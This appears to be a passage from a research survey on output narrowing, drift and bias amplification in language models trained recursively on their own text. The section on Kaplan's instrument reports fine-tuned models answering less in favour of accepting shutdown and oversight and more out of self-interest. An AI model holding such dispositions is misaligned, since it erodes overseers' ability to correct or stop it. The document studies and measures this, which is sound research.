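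Liu and Han compare directions by subtracting a model's average embedding in the first generation from its average in a later one, then calculating the cosine between the resulting vectors from different runs. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. In their loop of eight models with equal shares of the training pool, two runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.993 after five generations, which is strong evidence that a common influence shifted the writing style in both runs.

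They also separate speed from direction. They trace the path of one loop, find the point on it nearest to a model from another loop, and divide the gap between the loops into delay along the path and departure from it. When one model wrote 90% of the pool, delay made up 72% of the extra gap in one run and 64% in the other, so two loops can end up far apart mainly because one is slower.

The measured distance between models also depends on the choice of embedding. Liu and Han found that the eight models stayed about as far apart over five generations when measured with one text encoder, but the average distance between them fell by about four fifths when measured with another.

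### Why perplexity fails on repetitive text

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token. Lower values mean more predictable text, and researchers often treat a low perplexity as a sign of quality. Repetition can lower perplexity sharply. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to each token of a ten-token phrase when it first appears, which is a perplexity of 10. If the text then repeats the phrase nine times, and the model uses the context to predict each repeated token with a probability of 95%, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.3.

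Roe and colleagues therefore also calculate a block perplexity, in which the model sees only the part of the text that lies inside a short block. For a block of $m$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_m$, it is

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\right)^{-1/m}$$

In the example, blocks of ten tokens hide the earlier copies, so the perplexity stays near 10. Each block has to be too short to contain a full repetition.

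Perplexity on held-out human text avoids this problem because that text does not become repetitive, but it can still improve while the model narrows. When Zhang trained GPT-2 on its own outputs, this perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 in two generations, while the entropy of the model's predictions fell by a quarter. By the tenth generation, perplexity had risen to 208. Both narrowing and movement can raise perplexity on human text, so a rise does not show which has happened.

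Counting repeated phrases is not enough either. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han found that three models became incoherent within three generations even though nearly all their four-word sequences were still distinct. Perplexity and embeddings detected that failure.

### Displacement over many runs

Telling a push from an accident takes several runs, each with its own seed. Write $D_{i,k}$ for the displacement of run $i$ after $k$ generations, in units of the starting spread. With $R$ runs, the two main summaries are

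$$\bar D_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i D_{i,k}, \qquad Q_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i D_{i,k}^2$$

Movements in opposite directions cancel in the average signed displacement but not in the average squared displacement. For example, agreeableness might start at 50 with a spread of 15, with displacement measured in units of that spread. If two runs end at 40 and 60, the signed average is 0 and the squared average is 0.44. If both runs end at 60, the signed average is 0.67 and the squared average is still 0.44.

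How these averages grow gives further information about the cause. The table ignores random steps in the two rows with a push.

| What happens in the loop | Average signed displacement | Average squared displacement | Growth of the squared average from generation 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps of constant size | Near zero | Linear growth | 2.0 times |
| Random steps, 5% pull back | Near zero | Levels off | 1.6 times |
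| Constant push | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | 4.0 times |
| Constant push, 5% pull back | Levels off | Levels off | 3.1 times |
| No change, noisy measurement | Near zero | Flat, but above zero | 1.0 times |

The last row is easy to mistake for drift that soon reached a limit. When the starting and later means are each estimated from 100 outputs, sampling error alone gives a typical displacement of 0.14σ, or about two points on the agreeableness scale. If all the runs share one estimate of the starting mean, its error shifts every run in the same direction and looks like a small push. A large sample of the first model's outputs removes most of this shared error.

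With ten runs, the average squared displacement has an uncertainty of about 45% if the displacements are random, which makes it hard to tell linear growth from quadratic growth. The average signed displacement is a better test for a push, but even with ten runs of ten generations each, a push has to be almost a quarter the size of the random steps to have a 50% chance of being statistically significant.

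Quadratic growth with a signed average near zero means that each run keeps moving in its own direction. One possible cause is the reuse of random draws that Liu and Han describe in *Break Step*. They could detect shared draws before any training. When all prompts shared one seed, 6% to 9% of outputs from five models began with the same three words as another output, compared with at most 0.3% when each prompt had its own seed.

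A plateau also has several possible causes. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), which studies samples that a model repeatedly regenerates, summarises this kind of curve with two numbers: how quickly the distance from the start flattens, and the level it reaches. These numbers describe a plateau well but do not explain it. If the spread has vanished, the loop may have run out of variation. If the spread is intact, it is likelier that something is pulling the samples back towards the start, or that the distance measure has reached the end of its scale.

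### What the controls rule out

In a no-training control, the researcher leaves the model unchanged but samples and scores it as often as the models in the training loop, so any apparent change is measurement noise. Srivastava tested an alarm that went off when the number of distinct words and the evenness of their use changed in opposite directions. It went off for every unchanged model until he required both changes to exceed 0.20 bits.

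A human-data control separates the effects of self-training from those of fine-tuning in general by replacing the generated text with the same amount of human text and keeping the training procedure the same. In three such runs by Srivastava, the model used about 36% fewer distinct words and relied less on its most common word, as it did in the self-training loop. Yet its perplexity on held-out text fell by 40%, so these two changes in word use together are not evidence of damage from self-training. The human text has its own average for any trait, so the control may move too, and the relevant comparison is between the movements of the two loops.

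### An instrument for disposition drift

Kaplan published his instrument in October 2026 to detect changes in a model's dispositions, such as whether it accepts being shut down. He fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, a known share of it harmful, and tested the instrument on them. These were single rounds of fine-tuning on other models' text, so the results are not evidence about self-training loops, but the error analysis applies directly to such loops.

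The instrument has 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six paraphrases, and 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers. Because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan treats questions, not answers, as the independent units. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions per trait, which is a small sample by that standard, however many answers they collected.

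To measure noise, Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. He then had the judge score 600 answers a second time, and it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. More questions would therefore improve precision far more than a better judge. Rescoring cannot reveal a bias the judge repeats every time, but such a bias largely cancels when the same judge scores both versions of a model.

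For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about three points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer and 6.5 to 11 points for the less consistent ones. Halving this minimum takes four times as many questions. For every null result, he also gives an upper bound on the drift that could have gone undetected.

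A preliminary test covered seven dimensions of behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. If the other five dimensions had not moved, an equally weighted average would have fallen by only about five points, and movements in opposite directions could cancel completely. Selecting the dimensions that moved most exaggerates how far they moved, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two. On the new questions, self-interest changed by 12 points.

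The test settings mattered even more than the choice of dimension. One of the models can reason in writing before it answers. After it was trained on data that was 75% harmful, the same weights were tested with reasoning on and off. Its drift in self-interest was about one point with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and 30 points with reasoning off.

The instrument reports the rate of aligned answers, which cannot distinguish narrowing from movement in a self-training loop. Kaplan also had a second judge grade answers from 1 to 7, which would in principle allow a separate measure of spread. But 97% of the answers from one reference model received a 7, leaving almost no room to measure either narrowing or movement.

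### A minimal protocol

1. Choose the traits, the questions and the judge before starting. Use at least 30 questions per trait, worded so that the first model does not score near either end of the scale, and report each trait separately.
2. Sample the first model heavily, with several answers per question, and do it twice. This gives the starting mean, the starting spread and the measurement noise.
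3. Run the loop at least ten times, with a different seed for every prompt, generation and run. Add a few runs from a second starting level of the trait, a no-training control and a human-data control.
4. Measure every generation with the same sampling settings, number of answers and text length, even if the training settings differ. For models that reason, test with reasoning on and off.
5. For each run, report the mean, median, standard deviation and deciles in units of the starting spread, along with the 99th percentile if the sample is large enough. Add the effective number of answers at orders 0 and 2, and a check on coherence that repetition cannot fool.
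6. Plot the average signed displacement, the average squared displacement and the spread against the generation number, next to both controls. Give an interval for each, and for every null result the largest change it could have missed.
7. Save all the outputs, so that one version of a judge can score every generation again.

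## Experiments that measure narrowing in language models

Most experiments that train language models on their own text report a loss of variety. The loss ranges from near-total collapse within three generations to almost no change, and much of the difference comes from how the experimenters sample and select the text. Far fewer experiments record how the typical output shifts, and almost none compare the direction of that shift between runs.

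### The first experiments, and selection for likely text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on its own text. Within ten generations, the models were writing repeated phrases. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured variety more directly. According to a summary by Proskurina and colleagues, it found that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all became less diverse from one generation to the next.

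These results did not show how much of the narrowing came from finite samples and how much from the choice of text. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) tested one way of choosing text. It fine-tuned OPT-125M on Wikipedia text, ran the loop for ten generations with five seeds, and counted distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words of output. Variety collapsed when each generation trained only on the outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability. Keeping a random half of the outputs had no such effect, so the smaller training set did not cause the collapse.

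The same paper trained a tiny network from scratch in each generation on 60,000 characters of text, starting with Darwin's writing. Most of the loss came in the first generation, when the network misspelled most rare words. A loop can therefore look stable from the second generation onwards because the first network's imperfect fit has already caused most of the loss.

### Entropy falls before perplexity rises

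Zhang's *Silent Collapse* tested whether narrowing appears before the usual measures of quality get worse. Zhang trained a small model on simple children's stories and raised the generated share of the training text in steps from zero to 100%. The sampler used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, both of which sharpen the distribution. Zhang measured the entropy of each generation's predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts.

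Over five runs with different seeds, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and perplexity on held-out stories passed five times its best value at a median of generation 6. In every run, the narrowing, measured by entropy, reached its threshold before perplexity did.

GPT-2 behaved similarly over ten generations. Its perplexity on human text improved at first, but its entropy fell from 3.48 to 0.78, which is like going from choosing among 32 equally likely tokens to choosing between two.

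How much warning this gives depends on the thresholds. By the standards Zhang used for the story model, GPT-2 narrowed at generation 4 and collapsed at generation 7. But at generation 4 its perplexity was already more than twice its best value, so a developer watching for a doubling would have received both warnings at once.

Mixing real text into the training data stopped the collapse. In a GPT-2 loop with 10% real text, entropy fell to 1.69 in two generations, then recovered to 2.21 by the tenth. A story model trained on half real and half generated text did not collapse in any of five runs.

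Zhang also tried to repair narrowed models from one run. With 10% real text and 1,600 training steps, models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 all reached a perplexity of about 37 to 41, much worse than the 14 reached by the loop that had used half real text throughout. With only 0.5% real text and 400 steps, the generation 2 model ended at 64 and the generation 8 model at 124.

Zhang measured how far the model's internal representation moved at each step. The steps shrank as entropy fell, as they do in the bell-curve model. But Zhang did not measure how far the representation moved in total, or compare the direction of that movement between the five runs.

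### How repeated random draws cause fast collapse

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han traced a much faster loss of variety to the sampling software. They tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter removed very short or repetitive continuations and kept 2,100 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those texts alone, so the experiment used replacement with restarted training. The temperature was 1, and truncation removed the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability.

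When every prompt in every generation used the same seed, seven of the eight models lost most of their variety. By the third generation, only 4.5% to 38% of their four-word sequences were distinct. When each prompt in each generation had its own seed, the figure was at least 98% for all seven.

The arithmetic of the sampler explains the difference. To choose a token, vLLM draws a positive random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the largest result. A token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ wins with probability

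$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

where the remaining chance comes from the other tokens' numbers. Averaged over all values of $x$, this equals $p$, so each output on its own is a fair sample. But prompts that share a seed also share $x$. Take a token with a probability of 5% and a low draw, $x=0.051$, which is lower than 95% of draws. That token wins in about 38% of outputs. If the next model learns this rate and the same draw returns, the rate rises to 92%, and one generation later it exceeds 99%. A new draw would, on average, leave the rate unchanged.

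StableLM-2-1.6B narrowed in much the same way. The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions", which occurs in none of the prompts, appeared in 2 of 800 outputs before training, 16 after one generation, 577 after two and all 800 after three. When Liu and Han started from a different seed, every output ended up containing "powerful automotive German military" instead. The model narrowed in both runs, but the phrase it narrowed to depended on chance.

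Different models could also converge on the same text. "La County Public" reached 35% of outputs from StableLM-2-1.6B and 71% from SmolLM3-3B, another small model, which assigns most tokens the same numbers as StableLM does. The cause was a shared seed, although agreement between two models would usually suggest a shared cause in their training. When every prompt had its own seed, the phrase never appeared in either model's loop.

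The narrowing came partly from the weights and partly from the sampling. When Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed, the third-generation StableLM model's share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 15% to 82%, although its dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of outputs. The same weights can therefore look almost collapsed or fairly varied, depending on the sampling setup.

Duplicated outputs may have affected some published results. Liu and Han examined the code and data that Kazdan and colleagues released for their experiments with Google's Gemma-2-27B. The script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seed and asked for 64 outputs from each. When Liu and Han ran that call with a small substitute model, the 4,096 outputs contained only 64 different texts. In one released training set, three quarters of the 12,531 rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.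 This duplication reduced the number of independent samples, which makes random drift and narrowing faster, but the examination does not establish how much it affected the results.

### Movement without narrowing

With independent seeds and a temperature of 1, the models in *Break Step* lost almost no lexical variety in three generations. This fits the theory, in which resampling with 2,100 independent outputs per generation removes only about 0.1% of expected variety in that time. The sampler also penalised repeated words within each text, which may have helped keep the counts high. Srivastava found that such a penalty can hide a loss. At a temperature of 0.7, StableLM-2-1.6B narrowed slowly. Its share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 99.1% to 91.6% over six generations, with the largest drop in the last generation.

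The perplexity of the outputs, as measured by GPT-2 Large, still rose by between a third and about 100% over three generations in five of the eight models. Liu and Han followed two of these models for five generations, and in both the rise stopped after the third. StableLM-2-1.6B's perplexity rose from 94 to 145 and then stayed between 145 and 149. Perplexity levelled off both when each generation restarted from the original weights and in a version with continued training, so restarting may not explain the plateau.

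The other three models became incoherent while their phrases stayed distinct. By the third generation, 93% of outputs from one of them, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Liu and Han did not test whether the prompts or the training recipe caused this.

They also measured how far the average embedding of the outputs had moved, as one minus the cosine between the first average and a later one. In one mixed group of three models that shared a training pool, this distance after three generations was 0.038 with independent seeds and 0.041 with repeated seeds. But 99.6% of the pool's four-word sequences were distinct with independent seeds, compared with 82% with repeated seeds. The average embedding therefore moved about equally far whether or not the outputs narrowed.

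For small movements, this distance grows roughly as the square of the displacement. Random steps should therefore triple it between the first and third generations, and a constant push should multiply it by nine. It grew 5.6-fold in the group just described and 3.2-fold in a second group of three models. The 3.2-fold growth is close to what random steps would produce, while the 5.6-fold growth could reflect a push that weakens or a mixture of random steps and a constant push. Two runs of three generations each are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

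*Break Step* reports how far its loops moved but not in which direction. Two StableLM-2-1.6B loops with independent draws moved almost the same distance from their starting points, 0.0025 and 0.0024. A common push may have moved them the same way, or they may have moved in unrelated directions by chance. The nearly identical directions mentioned earlier come from a different loop in a different paper by Liu and Han, *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*. That comparison used average embeddings, not scores for a trait such as sycophancy.

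In *Break Step*, average output length rose in all five models that stayed coherent. At a temperature of 0.7, StableLM-2-1.6B's average rose from 92.5 words to 111.4 over six generations, but the gain fell from seven words in the first generation to just over one in the last. The sampler stopped every output at 128 tokens, so the average had little room left to rise. The limit may also have produced a long tail of short outputs, and if so, losing that tail would raise the average in every run. The filter also raised the average by discarding outputs under 20 words.

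### Code models get worse, whichever way they move

Song and colleagues ran five rounds of self-training on four models that write code. In each round, a model wrote code for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps. Without review, the share of correct answers on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, fell for every model.

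| Model | Correct before self-training | Correct after five rounds without review |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% |

The theoretical part of the paper describes the outputs of each round by a mean and a covariance matrix, but Song and colleagues report no measured values for either. Their theorem covers only the covariance, so it can't be used to predict how the mean changes. If each round of training preserves the standard deviation in one direction and multiplies it by 0.9 in another, the second direction has 12% of its original variance after ten rounds.

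The experiments don't measure the variety of the programs either. Their closest measure is the training loss, which halved for StarCoder2 between the first and fifth rounds. A lower loss means that the model predicted its training programs more accurately. This is consistent with narrowing, but the programs could also have been simpler or more familiar.

Correctness fell in all four models, but this does not show directed drift, where the models all move the same way. There are many more ways to break a program than to improve it, so models that move away from their starting points in unrelated directions will probably all write worse code.

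Filters changed the result but did not prevent the decline. On Qwen2.5-Coder, accepting only programs that compile raised the share of training samples that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but correctness was only 9.8% after five rounds. In another test, adding 250 fresh, verified programs per round did not help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% with the filter alone. In the bell-curve model, 250 independent human examples per generation would keep the centre within about 0.05 standard deviations of the human average. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain so large a decline. Errors in training or a poor match between the new programs and the test are more plausible causes.

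Song and colleagues also had each model review its own code, and kept the quarter that it rated most clearly "good" rather than "bad". The ratings rose while correctness fell. The researchers prove that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything a model is likely to write, the loop behaves as if there were no review. The effect of a model's own preferences can therefore disappear once it rates all its outputs equally.

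### Forecasting the loss of rare outputs

If narrowing follows regular rules, a developer might be able to predict it without running a long loop. Zhang and colleagues, in the study that used pictures of clothing, tried this with image models and ten kinds of simple generator that produce points on a plane, but not with language models. In the main experiments, each training set had 128 examples, some real and some generated. They tried to predict the chance that the typical core of a rare group would fall below half its original share within six rounds.

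The researchers trained many models for one generation each, on sets that contained different numbers of rare examples. This showed how the number of rare examples in a training set affects their share of the next model's output. From that they calculated the probability of every possible count in the following training set and repeated the calculation for six rounds:

$$R = \mu P^6 h$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting count, $P$ gives the probability of moving from one count to another in a round, and $h$ gives the probability that a model trained on a given final count has lost the core.

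For one type of image-style generator, the forecasts were 25.6% and 50.2% under two ways of adding noise to the generated points, while independent loops gave 26.4% and 52.4%. For nine of the ten generators, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points.

The tenth generator had an average error of 16.4 points. Its core kept shrinking in a way that single-generation training did not capture, because the effect of training changed over the rounds. A one-generation test can forecast tail loss well if every generation responds in the same way, but its forecast can be far off when the process builds up over many rounds.

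This study has far better replication than the language-model experiments, with 192 to 576 loops for many settings. It measures how much probability remains in chosen regions, not how the overall centre moves. A consistent loss of probability from one region does not show which other outputs became more likely.

### Where the experiments looked for a direction

| Experiment | Loop | Narrowing | Movement of the centre | Direction compared across seeds |
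|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Story model with five seeds; GPT-2 for ten generations | Entropy fell sharply | Size of latest step only | No |
| Liu and Han, *Break Step* | Eight models, three to eight generations, replacement | Fast with repeated draws, slow or slight without | Distance only | No, though the dominant phrases differed |
| Song and colleagues | Four code models, five rounds | Not measured directly | Not measured | No |
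| Zhang and colleagues | Image models and simple generators, six rounds | Forecast and measured for rare groups | Shares of chosen regions only | Average losses over many loops |

In experiments with language models, output often narrows when text generated by the model replaces the earlier training data, especially if sampling is sharpened or likely text is selected. The experiments don't establish a general rate of narrowing. Changing only how the software assigns seeds can turn a loss of most distinct phrases into almost no loss, so a rate measured in one training loop may not apply to another, even if the two look identical as described in a paper.

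A fall in entropy or in the number of distinct phrases does not show that a model's behaviour is moving in a constant direction. A model that settles on agreement and one that settles on contradiction may lose the same amount of variety. Measuring particular features can reveal more. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that surface markers become more common under self-training while deep syntax disappears. To test whether a trait drifts in a particular direction, researchers could score the saved outputs from these experiments on a fixed scale and check whether independent runs moved the same way.

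## Experiments that report a growing bias

The usual evidence that self-training moves behaviour in one direction comes from three studies of political and gender bias. They track biases that a model already has or picks up from human text, whereas Roe and colleagues implant a trait before self-training begins. All three studies report that an average moved, but none rules out contraction as the cause, and only one reports runs with several seeds.

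### A rightward shift in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) began with 1,518 US news articles, split equally between outlets that the ratings organisation AllSides rates as left, centre and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to make generation 0, then trained each of ten further generations only on text from the one before. To write a synthetic article, a model received the title and then successive 64-token blocks of a human article, and continued each with 64 tokens of its own. Decoding was deterministic, so each model always continued a given block the same way.

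A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled each synthetic article as left, centre or right. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on human-written articles.

Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right, 47.9% were centrist and about 5% leaned left. After fine-tuning on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. It peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. With 1,518 articles, the sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points, too small to explain the 14-point rise. But Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. Training involves chance even when decoding is deterministic, so a second run might have gone differently.

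The centrist share stayed near 35% throughout the loop, so the right gained almost entirely at the expense of the left, which fell from roughly 11% in generation 0 to almost nothing at the peak. This looks partly like tail loss, since the rarest category disappeared. If the left had vanished and the other two categories had kept their proportions, the right-leaning share would have reached about 61%. Tail loss alone does not explain the other seven points or so.

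Wang and colleagues also traced one NBC News article about Donald Trump and immigration. From generation 0 onwards, the synthetic versions replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants". By generation 4 the text repeated that the president was "a man of action", and the classifier gave a 99.5% probability that it leaned right. The same text included the claim that Barack Obama had signed an order suspending entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. By generation 10 the text was largely the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave a 58% probability that it leaned right. Some of the later labels therefore apply to text with hardly any political content.

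### Majority sharpening as a rival explanation

Deterministic decoding is an extreme form of sharpened sampling, so by the earlier temperature calculation the largest category could have grown without any push towards its views. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows that when models label data for their successors, bias amplification can stay bounded even after unlimited rounds if each model samples its answers from an accurately learned distribution. More human-labelled examples tighten the bound, but it is not guaranteed for a model that always gives its top answer.

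Wang and colleagues ran a second loop that helps distinguish between the explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on centrist articles alone, and its output became more centrist over the generations. A fixed push to the right should have moved this output to the right as well. The result would be expected from sharpening, because in each loop the category that was already largest grew. The comparison is imperfect, since the two loops also learned from different articles. Sharpening individual tokens also does not always favour the most common category.

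Sharpening could also explain why the right-leaning share levelled off well below 100%. The prompts came from the same human articles in every generation, and each prompt has its own most likely continuation. Once the model is nearly certain to produce that continuation, further training on greedily decoded text changes little.

GPT-2 did not return to its original behaviour, as a learner that sampled from its prior would. If it had, the right-leaning share would have fallen from 53.7% towards the original 46.8%, and the centrist share would have risen towards 48%. GPT-2 may instead have exaggerated its prior, but that is hard to distinguish from sharpening.

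An earlier version of the paper compared three ways of generating text, including beam search, which looks for a likely passage as a whole instead of choosing one token at a time. The right-leaning share rose after generation 2 under all three, so the result does not depend on one decoding method. But beam search also favours likely text. A loop with unsharpened, untruncated sampling and a fresh seed for every prompt would be a much better test.

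### What real articles changed

Wang and colleagues reversed the rise with each of two strategies, putting a random 10% of the real articles back into each round or keeping all the earlier data. Both brought the right-leaning share to about 42% at generation 10, below its level in generation 0 and in GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

Dilution alone would give similar figures. If every later model copied the political mix of its training data exactly, adding 10% balanced text per generation would lower the share from 53.7% to about 40% in ten generations. Under the same assumption, accumulation would lower it to 43.5% in generation 1, halfway between the human articles and generation 0's output, and keep it there. These calculations leave out whatever raised the share in the plain loop, yet they come close to the results. The real articles therefore seem to have suppressed that cause as well as diluting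 its effects, though one end point per strategy is weak evidence.

A third strategy was to overfit the model by making 25 passes over the data instead of five and removing weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting. Taori and Hashimoto's theory suggests that a model that fits its data very closely may behave like a sampler even when it doesn't sample. According to the earlier version of the paper, overfitting slowed the rise in bias in early generations but not in later ones, and the text deteriorated faster.

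In the loop that began with centrist articles, retaining real data kept the text coherent, but the share of centrist output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues count this as bias amplification without model collapse. However, all the real articles in this loop were centrist, so the model was becoming more like its human data, which sets an obvious end point for the shift. The final share was still below the data's 100%, though perhaps close to what the classifier, which makes some mistakes, would report for the human articles.

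### The claim of separate mechanisms

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and collapse have different causes inside the model. They examined 9,216 neurons, the network's computing units, across 66 models from six loops. For each neuron, they tested whether its changes between successive models tracked changes in political bias or in text quality. Bias was tracked by 3,243 neurons and quality by 1,033, including 389 that tracked both.

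A small overlap sounds like separation, but two groups of these sizes would overlap by chance in about

$$\frac{3{,}243 \times 1{,}033}{9{,}216} \approx 363$$

neurons. If the two processes used separate neurons, the overlap should be clearly smaller than that. The actual figure is slightly larger, and it fits independence: knowing that a neuron tracks quality says almost nothing about whether it tracks bias. The significance threshold was also loose. At the 5% level, about 460 of 9,216 neurons would pass by chance even if none had any connection with quality, which could account for nearly half of the 1,033. In the earlier version of the paper, which used a much stricter threshold, only one neuron's weights tracked quality, too few to say anything about overlap.

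The centrist loop with retained real data is better evidence that the two can occur separately, but it shows only that bias can grow while the text stays coherent. The text quality index scores each sentence from 0 for noise to 3 for clean, meaningful prose, and averages the scores. A model that wrote the same clean article every time would get the top score, so a steady index does not rule out contraction.

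### The theory behind the GPT-2 study

The paper also offers a theoretical account, which is more careful than the neuron comparison. It divides a model's weights into an unbiased part and a part $\theta_b$ that lies along a single direction of bias. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss $L$, so the outcome depends on the sign of

$$c_t = \frac{\theta_b}{\lVert\theta_b\rVert}\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

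If $c_t$ is negative, the step that makes the model fit its training text better also increases the bias. Wang and colleagues treat sampling error as an additional cause, which disappears as samples grow, while the effect of a negative $c_t$ does not. That distinction is sound, and it matches the earlier result that larger samples do not slow a constant push. But the condition amounts to little more than the statement that bias grows when training increases it. It doesn't predict when $c_t$ will be negative or whether it will stay negative.

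In their simulation, scores lie between 0 and 1. The pre-training data follow a distribution with a mean of 0.6, and the fine-tuning data follow a symmetric distribution centred on 0.5. Fine-tuning weights each example by the probability that the pre-trained model gave it. In every later round, the model trains on its own samples, weighted by its own probabilities. Each round uses 100,000 samples, so sampling error is negligible.

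Weighting a model's samples by its own probabilities squares those probabilities, which is what a temperature of 0.5 does. The curves belong to a standard family, the beta distributions, so we can calculate the whole sequence:

| Stage | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.500 | 0.224 |
| Generation 0 | 0.571 | 0.175 |
| Generation 1 | 0.583 | 0.137 |
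| Generation 2 | 0.591 | 0.103 |
| Generation 5 | 0.599 | 0.038 |
| Generation 10 | 0.600 | 0.007 |

Most of the movement happens in generation 0, when the pre-trained model's preferences are combined with the human data. That step puts the peak of the curve at 0.6, where it stays. In later rounds, the outputs cluster more tightly around the peak and the mean rises gradually towards it. The simulation shows that bias can grow without sampling error, as Wang and colleagues say, but the bias grows because the distribution narrows around a fixed peak, which limits the movement. When they removed the weighting, the distribution stayed where it was.

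### Gender bias in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on its own biographies for five iterations. They sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly sharpens the model's output distribution. They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continues the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so nearly half of each training text is still human. In few-shot generation, it is given three human examples and writes a whole biography.

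Their social-bias score comes from SoFA, a benchmark that measures how much a model's probabilities for stereotyped statements vary with the gendered term in them. Their main measure, the gender gap, uses a simpler task in which the model reads a biography and chooses between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession they subtract the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, then take the root mean square over all 28. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Under continued training, the results were as follows:

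| Iteration | Social-bias score, seeded | Social-bias score, few-shot | Gender gap, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 0.509 | 0.509 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.510 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 39.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 35.5% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.742 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 33.8% | 26.9% |
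| 5 | 1.020 | 0.714 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 32.1% | 24.6% |

With seeded text, the social-bias score doubled and was still rising at the end. With few-shot text, the score rose until iteration 3 and then fell, and the gender gap returned almost to its starting value.

Other measures show no trend, or one that could have a simpler explanation than growing bias. CrowS-Pairs gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped, and records which one the model assigns a higher likelihood. The model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of the gender pairs at the start. After five iterations, the figure was 55.6% with seeded text and 58.8% with few-shot text. The likelihood gap between the sentences grew by 38% with seeded text and 34% with few-shot text. Sharpening could explain this, because it makes a model more confident in its preferences without changing them. It could also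 explain the change in the social-bias score, which also depends on the size of likelihood differences.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model deteriorates in other ways. The first iteration with seeded text supports this conclusion, since the social-bias score rose by more than a quarter while MMLU hardly changed. But by iteration 3 the model had lost almost two fifths of its margin over guessing on MMLU. With few-shot text, MMLU had already fallen by 1.6 points at iteration 1, while the social-bias score had not changed. The researchers also cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 with seeded text. However, they measured it on each iteration's own training text, so it would also improve if the model's outputs became narrower.

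In a control, the model kept training on the human biographies. After four extra rounds, its MMLU score had fallen to 34.6%, close to the 33.8% of the seeded loop at the same stage, so most of the knowledge lost in that loop comes from prolonged training on short biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. The gender gap stayed between 11 and 13 in the control but reached 20 in the seeded loop, which is the study's best evidence that generated text matters. There is no such control for the social-bias score. The first round on human text had already raised it from 0.425 to 0.509, and five more rounds with the same increase would have taken it to about 0.93.

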